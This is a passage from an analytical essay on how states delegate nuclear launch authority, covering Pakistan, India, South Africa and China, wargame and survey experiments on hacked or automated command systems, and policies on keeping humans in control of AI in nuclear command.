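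Arceneaux therefore predicts conditional control, and finds it. In peacetime, Pakistan keeps the nuclear cores apart from the detonators and the warheads apart from the missiles. Analysts suggest these parts are at most ten kilometres apart, and perhaps at a single site. A twelve-character code locks the weapons, but technical teams at the bases can probably bypass it. Khan wrote in 2003 that the units holding the weapons must be "technically self-sufficient" and able to launch even if no order arrives. Mahmud Durrani, a retired general who later became national security adviser, suggested in 2004 that officers could put the codes together at their own bases.

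Pakistan's short-range missiles make it hard to avoid handing over authority early. Indian planners had developed an idea called Cold Start, in which the army would respond to a terrorist attack by seizing a strip of Pakistani territory to bargain with. Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a missile with a range of 60 to 70 kilometres that was in service by 2013. It cannot reach India's major cities, but it could hit an advancing column of tanks. Khalid Kidwai, who ran the military's Strategic Plans Division until 2013, said in 2015 that some people in India still saw room for a conventional war, and that Pakistan built the Nasr to close that gap.

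A missile with such a short range has to be deployed near the front, where the enemy may overrun it or cut its communications. The launcher is useless if the warheads and codes stay in the rear, but if they go forward, a battery commander facing imminent defeat holds a working nuclear weapon and becomes the frightened agent of the always/never dilemma. In 2002 Kidwai had listed the destruction of a large part of Pakistan's land or air forces among four events that could lead the country to use nuclear weapons. Troops at the front would probably know about such losses before anyone in the capital.

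Officially, control is centralized under a National Command Authority, which is chaired by the prime minister and oversees all nuclear forces, and Kidwai has called nuclear security in Pakistan "a non-issue". That claim and Arceneaux's account can both be true, since the prime minister may hold the right to order a strike while officers at the bases have, or can quickly acquire, the ability to carry one out.

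The evidence for early delegation is weaker than the evidence for separate storage. Khan and Durrani wrote roughly ten years before the Nasr entered service. Pakistani officials also want India to believe that field units might fire and the United States to believe that nobody can steal a warhead. They may have bluffed before. During a crisis over Kashmir in 1990, American analysts had intelligence that Pakistan's army chief had told technicians to assemble nuclear weapons. Washington sent a mission to both capitals, and India withdrew its armour. Arceneaux leaves open whether Pakistan had prepared the weapons or only pretended to.

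Pakistan's nuclear strategy has changed with the risk of losing a conventional war. During the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan, Pakistan could expect American help, and its nuclear threats were meant to alarm Washington into intervening. After the United States cut off military aid in October 1990, Pakistan began threatening India directly with first use, which requires weapons that troops can ready quickly. India's nuclear forces have also grown since then, but Arceneaux sees no matching change in how Pakistan controls its own. The hypothesis therefore fits Pakistan's response to the fear of losing a war well, but fits its response to the fear of a nuclear first strike poorly.

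Misconduct by an agent had the opposite effect. After the scientist A. Q. Khan passed nuclear technology to Iran and others, Pakistan set up a security division and began screening people in its nuclear programme every two years.

Fear of coups explains Pakistan's case less well than the theory suggests. The army, which carried out the coups, now controls the weapons. Separate storage in peacetime protects the high command from civilians, extremists and its own junior officers, but it does not protect an elected government from its generals.

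### India: exposed but unwilling to delegate

India lost a border war to China in 1962 and has nuclear-armed rivals on two sides. Until 2003 its command procedures were so loosely planned that an enemy might have prevented any retaliation by striking the leadership. India still kept all authority with the prime minister, although the argument from vulnerability implies that it would have given officers some emergency authority.

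Preparing an Indian nuclear weapon takes four steps: arming it, dispersing it, attaching it to a missile or aircraft, and releasing it to the military. Each needs approval from the prime minister's office. At least until the mid-2000s, the atomic energy department held the nuclear cores, a defence research agency held the triggers, and the armed forces had only the missiles and aircraft. If the prime minister dies, the authority to give the order passes to a designated civilian successor, not to a military officer.

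Arceneaux explains this by working through his questions. The mountains limit what China could do with its army, and India outnumbers Pakistan on land, at sea and in the air. Caste conflict and separatist movements have not endangered the political order, and the army has never challenged it. The military also has little autonomy. India abolished the post of commander-in-chief after independence, and its politicians resisted appointing a single chief of defence staff for decades, until Narendra Modi announced one in 2019. Arun Prakash, a retired admiral, told Arceneaux that politicians feared nuclear weapons would give the military too much power at home, and has called the result "a policy of segregation".

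The prediction held, though that depends on how one judges China. If China, which defeated India in 1962, counts as a decisively stronger neighbour, the theory wrongly predicts delegation. Arceneaux relies on the terrain and on Indian officials and retired officers who told him they considered the Chinese conventional threat modest. Some of his evidence for low military autonomy also overlaps with what he wants to explain. For example, the air force was the only service that knew about the weapons programme before 1998, and it knew little, but this is itself an instance of tight nuclear control. In the later paper he says he measures autonomy outside nuclear affairs to avoid this circularity. The abolition of the post of commander-in-chief is evidence of that kind.

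India is losing its oldest safeguard, the storage of warheads apart from missiles and under civilian control. It has begun to put missiles in sealed canisters with the warheads already attached, and submarines on patrol cannot keep their warheads in a civilian store on land. Officials and retired commanders told Arceneaux that codes and procedures would keep control in civilian hands. If so, Indian crews will depend on codes from outside, as American submariners do, and India will remain vulnerable to an attack on the people who send the codes. It has so far been willing to accept that risk.

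### South Africa: tighter control in a worsening war

South Africa's white-minority government fought a long border war in the 1970s and 1980s against Angolan forces backed by Cuban troops and Soviet supplies. The United Nations imposed an arms embargo in 1977. The African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, attacked targets inside the country from bases in Mozambique. South African leaders spoke of a "total onslaught". But Arceneaux judges that no neighbour could have conquered South Africa. Cuban and Angolan troops threatened Namibia, which South Africa occupied, but could not have advanced across South Africa itself. He predicts assertive control because the regime did face a serious threat at home.

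South Africa is the best-documented of the four cases, because the government gave up its weapons and many of its papers later became public. Arceneaux used records of a cabinet committee and a 1990 memorandum by the chief of the defence force describing the procedure. In 2016 he also interviewed three men who had designed, managed or reviewed the arsenal.

Each bomb was stored as two halves in separate vaults. To open one vault, the president had to send orders through two ministers to the heads of the defence force and the Atomic Energy Corporation. Each head supplied half of a code, and an official of the state arms company, Armscor, then unlocked the vault. They had to repeat the process for the other half. A mechanical lock kept the assembled weapon from working, and civilian leaders would send the aircrew the arming code only just before the drop.

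South Africa planned at first to keep other countries uncertain about whether it had nuclear bombs. If a serious threat arose, the government would reveal them privately to the United States and hope that it stepped in. If the United States did not, South Africa would announce the bombs or test one. Leaders did not intend to go further and use them. Officials told Arceneaux that using one against Soviet-backed troops would have been "suicide".

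By the mid-1980s the war was going worse, and planners feared the bombs would not be ready in a crisis. André Buys, an Armscor official, led a review of strategy and operations in 1985. His committee gave the two chains of command a formal basis and confirmed the mechanical locks. In 1987 and 1988 the armed forces pressed for a battlefield role, long-range missiles and fourteen simple warheads instead of seven. President P. W. Botha refused, partly because of the cost and partly because he wanted the weapons only for deterrence. Officers gained no additional authority even though the danger had grown.

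Distrust of the generals does not explain this. Botha had been defence minister for thirteen years, depended on the army politically and worked closely with its chief. Feaver's argument about trust predicts that such a state would delegate some authority. Yet several senior officers did not know the bombs existed. Even the foreign minister, Pik Botha, learned of the programme in 1977 from the American ambassador, who showed him satellite photographs of a test site.

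Arceneaux argues that the leaders kept control of the bomb because they feared for the regime, which any nuclear use would have destroyed. A 1988 foreign ministry memorandum called such use "a no-win assurance of self-destruction". The purpose of the weapons explains the leaders' control at least as well. The weapons were meant to frighten Washington into helping, which required a test shaft and diplomats but not field commanders with codes. Arceneaux accepts that doctrine fits the case, but he thinks fear for the regime produced both the doctrine and the controls.

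F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered the dismantling of all of South Africa's six nuclear bombs. By then Soviet and Cuban support for Angola was shrinking, so the danger abroad had eased. Other states kept their weapons when the Cold War ended, but South Africa's leaders also expected to lose power and did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the ANC.

### Comparing the explanations

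The table shows what each explanation would predict for these three states, as Arceneaux restates them.

| Explanation | Pakistan | India | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust between civilians and officers (Feaver) | Assertive | Delegative | Delegative |
| Vulnerable arsenal (Feaver and Sagan) | Delegative | Delegative | Not delegative |
| Doctrine (Narang) | Delegative | Assertive | Assertive |
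| Arceneaux's three questions | Conditional | Assertive | Assertive |
| Control that Arceneaux found | Conditional | Assertive | Assertive |

Trust does not predict delegation in any of the four countries, which seems to conflict with the conclusion that it shaped the Soviet, British and North Korean arrangements. The difference may be that trust affects whom a leader chooses after deciding to delegate, whereas Feaver used it to predict whether and how far a state would delegate. South African leaders, for example, trusted their generals but had no task to delegate to them.

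Vulnerability explains India's case poorly and does not explain Pakistan's separate storage in peacetime. Britain also counts against it, because delegation there came before the fear of a Soviet strike and outlasted it. In 1954, the chiefs of staff told Bomber Command that it could get its nuclear force moving before ministers had authorised the move. Arceneaux notes that British politicians began to fear a Soviet strike on the bombers only later, and that the navy kept its ability to fire after the Soviet Union collapsed.

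Among the alternative explanations, nuclear doctrine comes closest to matching the performance of Arceneaux's own theory. He points out that doctrine cannot explain why Pakistan, which threatens to fire first, waits for a crisis before readying its weapons, or why India and Britain, which both plan to fire late, have such different controls. He regards it as a supplement to his theory, since a threatened state may choose its doctrine and its controls for the same reasons.

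### China: decades of exposure without delegation

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. For decades it had only a small missile force, and both superpowers were possible enemies. A surprise attack might have destroyed most of the force, but China still stored its warheads away from the missiles. Orders to use them had to come from the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. The scholars John Lewis and Xue Litai, whom Arceneaux quotes, write that a launch stops automatically if any step fails verification. As far as outsiders know, no field commander could have retaliated alone if the leaders had died.

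China was vulnerable but did not delegate. Arceneaux attributes this to the party's refusal to let soldiers run their own affairs, but his explanation depends on two judgements. The first is that the Soviet Union, which fought China on their border in 1969, was not a conventionally superior neighbour, because China often had more than twice as many troops in the region and Soviet supply lines could not have supported a deep invasion. The second is that the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's violent campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society, did not endanger the regime, because it left Mao stronger. His theory would have predicted delegative control if he had judged the Soviet threat differently, and conditional control if he had changed both judgements, but China had neither kind of control.

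Another possible explanation is that China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and a state that will only retaliate does not need ready weapons at the front. But the promise does not explain why China's leaders made no known provision for their own deaths. Britain also plans to fire late, yet it gives its submarine captains everything they need to launch.

Chinese leaders may also have believed that a few surviving weapons were enough. Suppose that China had 20 missiles able to reach American cities and that an attack had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average only two would survive, but the chance that at least one did would be about 88 per cent. Few American presidents would accept the likely loss of a city in exchange for disarming China. If so, Chinese leaders did not feel vulnerable even though their missiles were,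 and the hypothesis depends on what the principal expects.

That calculation assumes that someone survives to give the order and that crews can collect the warheads from storage. Confidence that a few weapons would survive therefore addresses the loss of weapons but not the loss of leaders. China seems to have accepted the danger of decapitation, and distrust of commanders explains that better than confidence does.

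These explanations are hard to separate in the older record because they all predict tight control. They differ on what should happen when the danger grows. Better American sensors, precise conventional missiles and missile defences all reduce the number of Chinese warheads likely to reach their targets. That should weaken Chinese leaders' confidence that a few surviving warheads are enough, but it gives them no reason to distrust their commanders less.

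China's recent behaviour suggests that its confidence has weakened. In 2021, researchers studying commercial satellite images found roughly 300 new missile silos under construction. The US Department of Defense has reported that China is building a warning network and wants to be able to launch before an enemy's missiles land, a posture the department calls "early warning counterstrike". Greater wealth and ambition may also help explain the larger force, but they do not explain why China would want to be able to launch within minutes.

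When time is short, launching on warning lets leaders in Beijing give the order while they are still alive, so it can replace pre-delegation to officers in the field. But a missile cannot leave its silo in minutes if its warhead is in a distant store. Crews would need complete weapons in peacetime, and only codes and procedures would then keep them from being able to fire. By Arceneaux's physical measure, China would have moved away from assertive control without granting any officer the right to decide.

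The leaders would also lose some real authority to the officers watching the sensors, because the leaders would have only minutes to question a warning. Before China had early warning, a false alarm could do little harm because its force was too slow to react. With a faster force, an error like the Soviet one of 1983 could lead to a launch.

China's leaders still distrust their commanders. In 2023 Xi Jinping replaced both of the top officers of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, and Arceneaux still classed China's control as assertive that year. If outsiders ever learn who holds the codes, that will be the best evidence of which threat the leadership fears more. A leadership that mainly distrusts its commanders would invest in faster communications and better locks but keep the codes in Beijing, whereas one that had come to fear decapitation more would have to let others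 hold some of the codes outside Beijing.

### How much the cases can bear

In his dissertation, Arceneaux counts seven correct predictions out of eight, leaving out North Korea for lack of data. In the later paper, he counts nine out of ten, including North Korea. Since only eight states qualify, some must be counted more than once. The incorrect prediction is for Israel, whose armed forces have great autonomy but apparently little control over nuclear weapons.

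His theory is right about six of the seven states other than North Korea, but that score is less impressive than it looks. By his account four of the seven use assertive control, so someone who guessed "assertive" every time would be right about four. Applying the theory also requires two or three judgements about each state, and for most states he could already see the probable outcome when he made them.

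Cold War France is the only case with a stronger adversary close by and no serious threat to the regime at home, the combination that matters most for the hypothesis. French army units then held short-range nuclear missiles intended to deter a Soviet advance. France withdrew them after the Soviet Union collapsed, as the hypothesis would predict. But French submarine commanders appear to have kept the ability to fire without political approval. The hypothesis doesn't explain this, so Arceneaux attributes it to military autonomy instead. He acknowledges that Bruno Tertrais, a specialist on French nuclear policy, describes a more centralised system.

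Researchers also tend to infer a state's controls from its strategy, which weakens their evidence. Arceneaux, for example, reasons that North Korea would have to delegate early because its doctrine emphasises striking first. South Africa's controls do not have to be inferred, because its written procedures survive, and its government kept control as the war got worse. Pakistan is the strongest of the four cases for the hypothesis, but the evidence relies heavily on statements by Pakistani officials and retired officers, and Pakistan benefits if India believes them.

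## A wargame with 580 players: what people do when told their command system can be hacked

A wargame comes closer than Pakistan's history to testing whether generals with a safer command system would keep the codes in the capital, because researchers can change the system and compare what players do. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) put 580 people in charge of an invented country and told some of them that an enemy could cut their communications with their nuclear weapons. They compared these players' plans with those of players who did not face this threat.

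### Two crises and four kinds of team

The players formed 115 teams, most of them with four to six members, and each team acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State. Its rival, Other State, had equal forces and wanted a territory called Gray Region. In the first crisis, Other State stirred up a revolt in Gray Region, claimed the territory and said it would defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invaded Our State and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the players learned that it was considering using nuclear weapons first. For each crisis, the team wrote a plan, chose from a list of sixteen actions and described the outcome it wanted. Each player then filled in a survey. The game took about three hours.

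The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. Teams in one group had an *exploit*, meaning a way to hack into Other State's nuclear command system. Teams in another had a weakness of the same kind in their own system. A third group had both, and the fourth had neither. Every team received handouts on both the exploit and the weakness, so teams without the weakness read that their system had none.

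The vulnerable teams read that Other State had gained access to their command system and rated its chances of a successful attack as high. The attack would stop Our State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. It would be fairly covert, and it was unclear how to fix the weakness. The handout describing the exploit used almost the same words with the two countries reversed.

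Schneider and colleagues consider an attack this damaging unlikely unless a state has built a highly centralised command system with few backups. They exaggerated the danger on purpose because earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely affect how people behave in a crisis. If they had tested only a mild weakness and found no effect, they could not have ruled out an effect from a severe one.

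The wargame was meant to compare three possibilities. Fear that their command system could be hacked might lead teams to strike first, or to accept riskier arrangements such as alerts, delegation and automation. Doubt might make them cautious instead. Or the main danger might be that teams with an exploit would attack because they were confident it would work.

### Vulnerable teams held back

In the first crisis, a third of the teams put their nuclear forces on alert and none used nuclear weapons. In the second crisis, which 97 of the teams played, 81 per cent went on alert and 9 per cent used nuclear weapons.

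| Group | Teams | On alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis | Used the exploit in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and weakness | 30 | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Exploit only | 27 | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Weakness only | 29 | 28% | None | Had none |
| Neither | 29 | 28% | None | Had none |

Having an exploit affected what teams did much more than having a weakness. In the first crisis, teams with only the weakness went on alert exactly as often as teams with neither. In the second, teams with only the weakness were the least likely of the four groups to go on alert, while almost 90 per cent of teams with an exploit did. Every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. Confidence seems to have made teams with an exploit bolder. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote that they would try to disable Other State's nuclear forces, and 39 of them planned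 to hack its command system as part of the attempt.

Only about nine teams used nuclear weapons, so the gap between the two groups with an exploit is just two or three teams. The zeros in the lower half of the table are also little evidence that the weakness restrained anyone, because teams with neither an exploit nor a weakness used no nuclear weapons either.

The surveys are more direct evidence of restraint. Among players whose teams had the weakness but no exploit, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said the weakness had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. No team said it used nuclear weapons because it feared the weakness. Only one vulnerable team had a majority who said the weakness had encouraged nuclear use, and that team also had an exploit.

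Some of this restraint came from doubt that the weapons would work. One player said, "we didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit." Another doubted whether the country's deterrent was real. Leaders who hold fire for that reason still fear being unable to retaliate, and the hypothesis predicts that this fear will lead them to delegate.

### Passing on the decision to launch

Many teams did respond to the weakness by passing launch authority to lower-level commanders or by automating the launch. Schneider and colleagues quote four such plans:

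- A team with only the weakness wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces", so that Other State would expect retaliation even if it struck first. "Dead Hand" is a nickname for the Soviet Perimeter system.
- Another team with only the weakness planned to protect its command system by disabling it and bringing it to "an autonomous level".
- A third would announce publicly that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own authority if Other State used nuclear weapons or if Our State lost the war.
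- A team with both the weakness and an exploit delegated in the milder first crisis. Its lower-level commanders were to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a nuclear attack or for a successful attack on the command system, and the team would inform Other State of this.

The last plan would have let commanders start a nuclear war over a hacked network, and they might have struggled to tell an attack from an ordinary breakdown. Eisenhower's orders to his Atlantic commander carried a similar risk. The third plan delegated more authority than the fear of being cut off requires, since a country can lose a war while all its communications are working.

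In three of the four plans, the team seems to have wanted its rival, Other State, to know that retaliation no longer depended on the team's command system. These teams hoped this would give Other State less reason to hack the system. Eisenhower gave up this deterrent benefit by keeping his instructions secret.

Schneider and colleagues do not report how many teams delegated or automated, either overall or in each group, so the evidence that vulnerability led to delegation is qualitative. All four teams quoted had the weakness, as expected, since they are quoted to illustrate its effect. Teams without the weakness may have delegated too, perhaps to prepare for retaliation after an attack they launched. Random assignment allows alert rates to be compared across the groups, but without a count of the teams that delegated, the study cannot show whether the weakness made delegation more common.

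Vulnerable teams also tried remedies other than delegation. Many proposed to repair the weakness or demonstrate that their system could withstand an attack, even though their handout gave them no way to do either. One player wrote that the weakness encouraged a return to analogue equipment as well as more autonomy for commanders. A team that had both the weakness and an exploit assumed its own system was compromised and decided to hack Other State's first to buy time.

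### How far the game resembles a real decision

No city was at risk in the game, and players faced no real consequences for approving a dangerous plan. Schneider and colleagues argue that a long group discussion still absorbs people more than a questionnaire does. When they tested people's memory of the scenario, 97.5 per cent of players in an online version of the game answered correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who took the same exercise as a survey. This shows that players paid attention, but not that they felt the fear or responsibility of a real cabinet.

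Delegation probably looked better than it is because the teams had no opponent. Teams got no response to their plans, and the second crisis unfolded the same way whatever they had done in the first. A team that delegated could expect the benefit without ever seeing a commander fire by mistake or Other State delegate in return. A team could also delegate in a single sentence, whereas Eisenhower's officials took about two years to turn an approved authorisation into instructions.

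The players had no reason to distrust their own officers either, so the game cannot show what a government with a vulnerable command system would do if it also feared a coup.

The players included students, naval officers, nuclear engineers and at least one former head of state, and 71 per cent were American. About 15 per cent described themselves as cyber experts and 16 per cent as nuclear experts. Expertise did not obviously make teams more cautious. Six of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, compared with three of the other 49. The setting may have mattered more. All 17 teams in Norway and Argentina, made up mostly of naval officers, went on alert in the second crisis, compared with 9 of the 16 online teams. Only one of those 17 was among the teams that had the weakness alone, so the low alert rate in that group may partly reflect who happened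 to be in it.

Some players also ignored their handouts. In the second crisis, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included a cyberattack on Other State's command system in their plans. The four groups therefore differed less in practice than intended.

Finally, the two countries were equally strong, so the game tested how people respond to having weak communications but not to being the weaker country. A government in Pakistan's position might be less restrained than these teams were.

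A later series of games came closer to measuring delegation. *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* (Schneider, 2021) tested two kinds of problem: the structure of a country's early-warning network, and cyber weaknesses in the submarines, aircraft and missile launchers that carry its nuclear weapons. This time the game's staff played the adversary, and each team made two linked moves. On the order form, the Hoover Institution's *Strategic Plan* (2023), players could tick a box to put their forces on alert and pre-delegate authority to launch, and could make this conditional on credible warning of a nuclear launch or on concerns about their ability to command the weapons. They could tick another box to automate the launch on warning.

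Those conditions correspond to the loss of time and the loss of communications, so counting the boxes in each group would test the hypothesis much more directly than quotations can. But the briefing may have influenced the answers. One of the sample plans in the Hoover Institution's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game* (2023) put nuclear forces on alert and pre-delegated launch authority to the commanders of individual submarines, aircraft or launchers. Players unsure what to do could have copied it.

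### A safer network as an alternative

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a review of the research, Schneider (2026) argues that the danger from hackers depends on the shape of the network they attack. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can disable much of it. A network with many small centres and several routes between them fails gradually, but it costs more and is harder to control.

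Schneider combines this difference with whether nuclear and conventional forces share a network. An enemy is most tempted to strike first against a few large hubs that serve only nuclear forces, because it can be fairly sure what a cyberattack will disable. If the hubs serve both kinds of force, an enemy fighting a conventional war may accidentally damage the nuclear system, and the other side may respond with nuclear weapons. Many small shared centres make that less likely, but their complexity raises the risk of accidents. Many small centres reserved for nuclear forces are the safest and most expensive option.

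Schneider warns that a state might delegate authority because it fears hacking, and that this would create a further danger. If hackers could blind the centres that process warning data, a state might no longer trust its ability to retaliate, and might put its forces on alert and pre-delegate authority to their crews. A small fault or false data could then cause a launch, because the crews would have very little time to decide whether an error was the start of an attack. Schneider considers hacking a central command post extremely difficult, and thinks false data is a likelier and more dangerous method. But fear of the more difficult attack could be enough to make a state delegate, whether or not anyone can carry it out. Schneider gives no example of a state that has delegated for this reason.

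The review also contains evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis. Command posts have been among the most fragile parts of nuclear systems for decades, and Schneider describes this as a conscious choice. Having only a few places that can order a launch makes it harder for a rogue officer or politician to start a war. Leaders who accept this fragility know they are exposed and still put control first, although the United States has at times also pre-delegated launch authority.

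Schneider recommends adding overlapping command and data centres, or at least defending the existing ones better. Suppose each command post had an even chance of surviving a cyberattack, and posts failed independently. A state with one post would lose contact with its forces half the time, while a state with four would lose contact only about 6 per cent of the time. That is below the 11 per cent threshold in the earlier illustration, so delegation would no longer be worthwhile. But posts that run the same software may all fail together, and each additional post that can order a launch is another possible source of an unauthorised order.

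Schneider also writes that a new nuclear state such as North Korea would need only "a small nudge" about the vulnerability of its command system to use its weapons first. In the wargame, most players who were told their command system was vulnerable showed restraint, but they governed a country as strong as its enemy. Whether a much weaker state would do the same is still unknown.

### Does a machine make a threat more believable?

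Several teams in the wargame hoped that announcing delegation or automation would deter Other State, but nobody was playing Other State. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested how such an announcement looks to the people it is meant to deter.

A leader who threatens a nuclear-armed enemy with a nuclear attack is threatening something close to suicide, so the enemy may expect the leader to back down. A computer takes that danger into account only if someone programs it to. Leaders can "tie their hands" by switching on an automated system, which makes it harder for them to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other.

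They ran three experiments in Britain, all set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns that Russia will fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, Russia's AI will launch automatically if its warning systems detect a NATO missile or strike aircraft. In both versions, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

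| | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference; about 39% either way |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
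| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

The first experiment used the strongest wording, telling people that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Of those who read this, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read that Putin would decide. The other two experiments left that sentence out, since a real system might allow someone to override it. The members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order, while members of the public read only one.

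Automation made the MPs less willing to defy Russia but no more convinced that it would fire, and these answers are hard to reconcile. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved and preferred not to gamble. MPs may also have thought that voters would more readily accept an unprecedented automated threat as a reason for backing down.

An earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), also reports reactions to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. After that warning, MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 34.3 per cent. The figure was 38.5 per cent when Putin made an explicit nuclear threat and 39.1 per cent when the threat was automated. For the MPs, almost all the gain in credibility came from making the threat explicit, which requires no delegation.

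A weak state that announced an automated system might gain less from it than Russia did in these experiments. Without an intelligence report confirming that the system was switched on, its rival might suspect a bluff, though a test could make the claim more convincing. Some people who expect a machine to fire by accident might back down, but a frightened rival with the means might try to destroy the system before it could launch.

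Russia in these experiments also had a different problem from a state that fears decapitation. It had invaded a neighbour and still had a large nuclear arsenal, so the doubt was whether Putin would be willing to use it. A state that fears decapitation worries that its government might be killed in the first minutes of a war, leaving nobody able to order retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz write that leaders without a secure second-strike capability might see automation as a way to deter such an attack, but they did not test this. They also compared the machine only with Putin, so their results cannot show whether it would be more convincing than an officer with pre-delegated authority.

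Their findings suggest that secure states could also have a reason to automate, or to say that they have. An aggressor confident that it could retaliate might do either to make its threats more frightening. So an announcement like North Korea's in 2022 is, on its own, weak evidence of what a state's leaders fear.

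## AI in nuclear command: will the least secure states automate most?

In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues predicted that the more a nuclear-armed state doubted its ability to retaliate after a first strike, the more attractive it would find automation, including kinds that secure states would consider too risky. They reasoned that making a warning system more sensitive reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. A state with submarines hidden at sea can tolerate a missed attack because it can still retaliate, while a state with a few missiles at known sites might lose them all.

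Suppose that a state would lose *F* by firing on a false alarm and *M* by holding fire during a real attack. Leaders who want to minimize their expected loss should fire only if the probability of a real attack is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If most of the state's weapons would survive an attack, so that *M* is only a twentieth of *F*, the threshold is about 95 per cent. The same warning could therefore lead an exposed state to fire and a secure one to wait.

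Horowitz and colleagues mostly used "automation" to mean programs that follow rules written by people. They thought machine learning was too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) applies the prediction to modern AI and adds that the danger depends on how much people trust the technology. Early on, they tend to trust it too much and stop looking for errors. After some disappointments, they may trust it too little, even though it has improved. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, kept muzzle-loading rifles when better repeating rifles were available. With experience, trust comes to match performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

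Horowitz considers the period of overtrust the most dangerous, because officers may then believe a false warning. Undertrust is also risky, since leaders might ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm or given them more time. A little distrust may still help protect against overconfidence.

AI systems for nuclear warning may never be well calibrated, because no country has sensor data from a large nuclear attack and developers have to train the systems on simulations. Horowitz and colleagues warn that years of accurate results in peacetime could also make leaders overconfident about how a system would perform in a crisis.

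### Five jobs a machine could do

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that American doctrine separates nuclear command and control, the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from the communications that support it. A state could automate most of its communications and still leave every decision to people. The table divides the work into five jobs.

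| Job | Example | What people still decide | How authority could move anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The Soviet Oko satellites | Whether the warning is real | Officers pass on alarms without questioning them |
| Advice | VRYAN, a Soviet intelligence program | What to do | Leaders treat the program's assessment as fact |
| Transmitting orders | A US network that could deliver launch messages even if the command centres were gone | Whether to give the order | Fewer people have a chance to stop a mistaken order |
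| Uncrewed delivery | Poseidon, a Russian nuclear torpedo | Whether to send the weapon | The weapon waits or patrols out of reach |
| Launch | The automatic trigger that a Soviet marshal reportedly rejected | Whether to switch the system on | The program makes the final decision |

VRYAN, a Soviet computer program, is an early example of fear leading a state to automate advice. By the late 1970s Soviet leaders increasingly suspected that the United States was seeking decisive military superiority. The KGB developed VRYAN to compare the strength of the two sides and warn leaders when only a pre-emptive nuclear strike could prevent that superiority. Horowitz and colleagues write that intelligence officers tended to submit data that matched leaders' existing beliefs, so the program's output reinforced their fears. Those fears peaked in 1983 during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, when Moscow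 allegedly raised the readiness of some forces. VRYAN had no authority to issue orders, but its output could influence a decision to strike first.

### What the nuclear states are doing

The United States, which has one of the most secure arsenals, has kept AI away from decisions about nuclear use. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Congress called for the same in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense, which is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although it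 has made some progress in using AI to defend nuclear command networks against hackers.

China fits the prediction better in early warning than in launch decisions. American officials worry most about false alarms, but Chinese officials worry more that their warning systems will miss a sudden attack on their nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that China was investing heavily in AI to support decisions, partly for this reason. There is no public sign that China wants AI to decide on a launch. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence about the military's priorities, but published requests would probably omit a secret nuclear project.

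Russia opened a National Defence Control Centre in Moscow in 2014 to combine information for conventional and nuclear operations, and has invested in AI partly to analyse that information. In 2012 a Russian air force general said the country could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. American commanders have instead favoured crewed bombers. General Robin Rand, who then led the US Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, especially for nuclear missions.

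Pakistan and North Korea should be the clearest test because they are much more exposed. Horowitz expects both to find automation relatively tempting but names no AI programme in either country. North Korea's 2022 law provides for an automatic strike, but people following a written order could carry one out without any machine.

The prediction therefore remains largely untested in the least secure states. Those states may also be the least able to build the systems they want, as North Korea's weak early-warning system suggests. A weak state might want automation out of fear but never manage to build a working system, so the lack of one doesn't show that fear had no effect.

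### A torpedo without a crew

Poseidon, also called Status-6, is the best-known example supporting the prediction. President Vladimir Putin confirmed in March 2018 that Russia was developing this uncrewed underwater vehicle, which could carry a very large nuclear warhead. He presented it as a response to American missile defences, which a torpedo avoids. Russian leaders feared that the United States could destroy many of their missiles with precise conventional weapons and intercept the rest.

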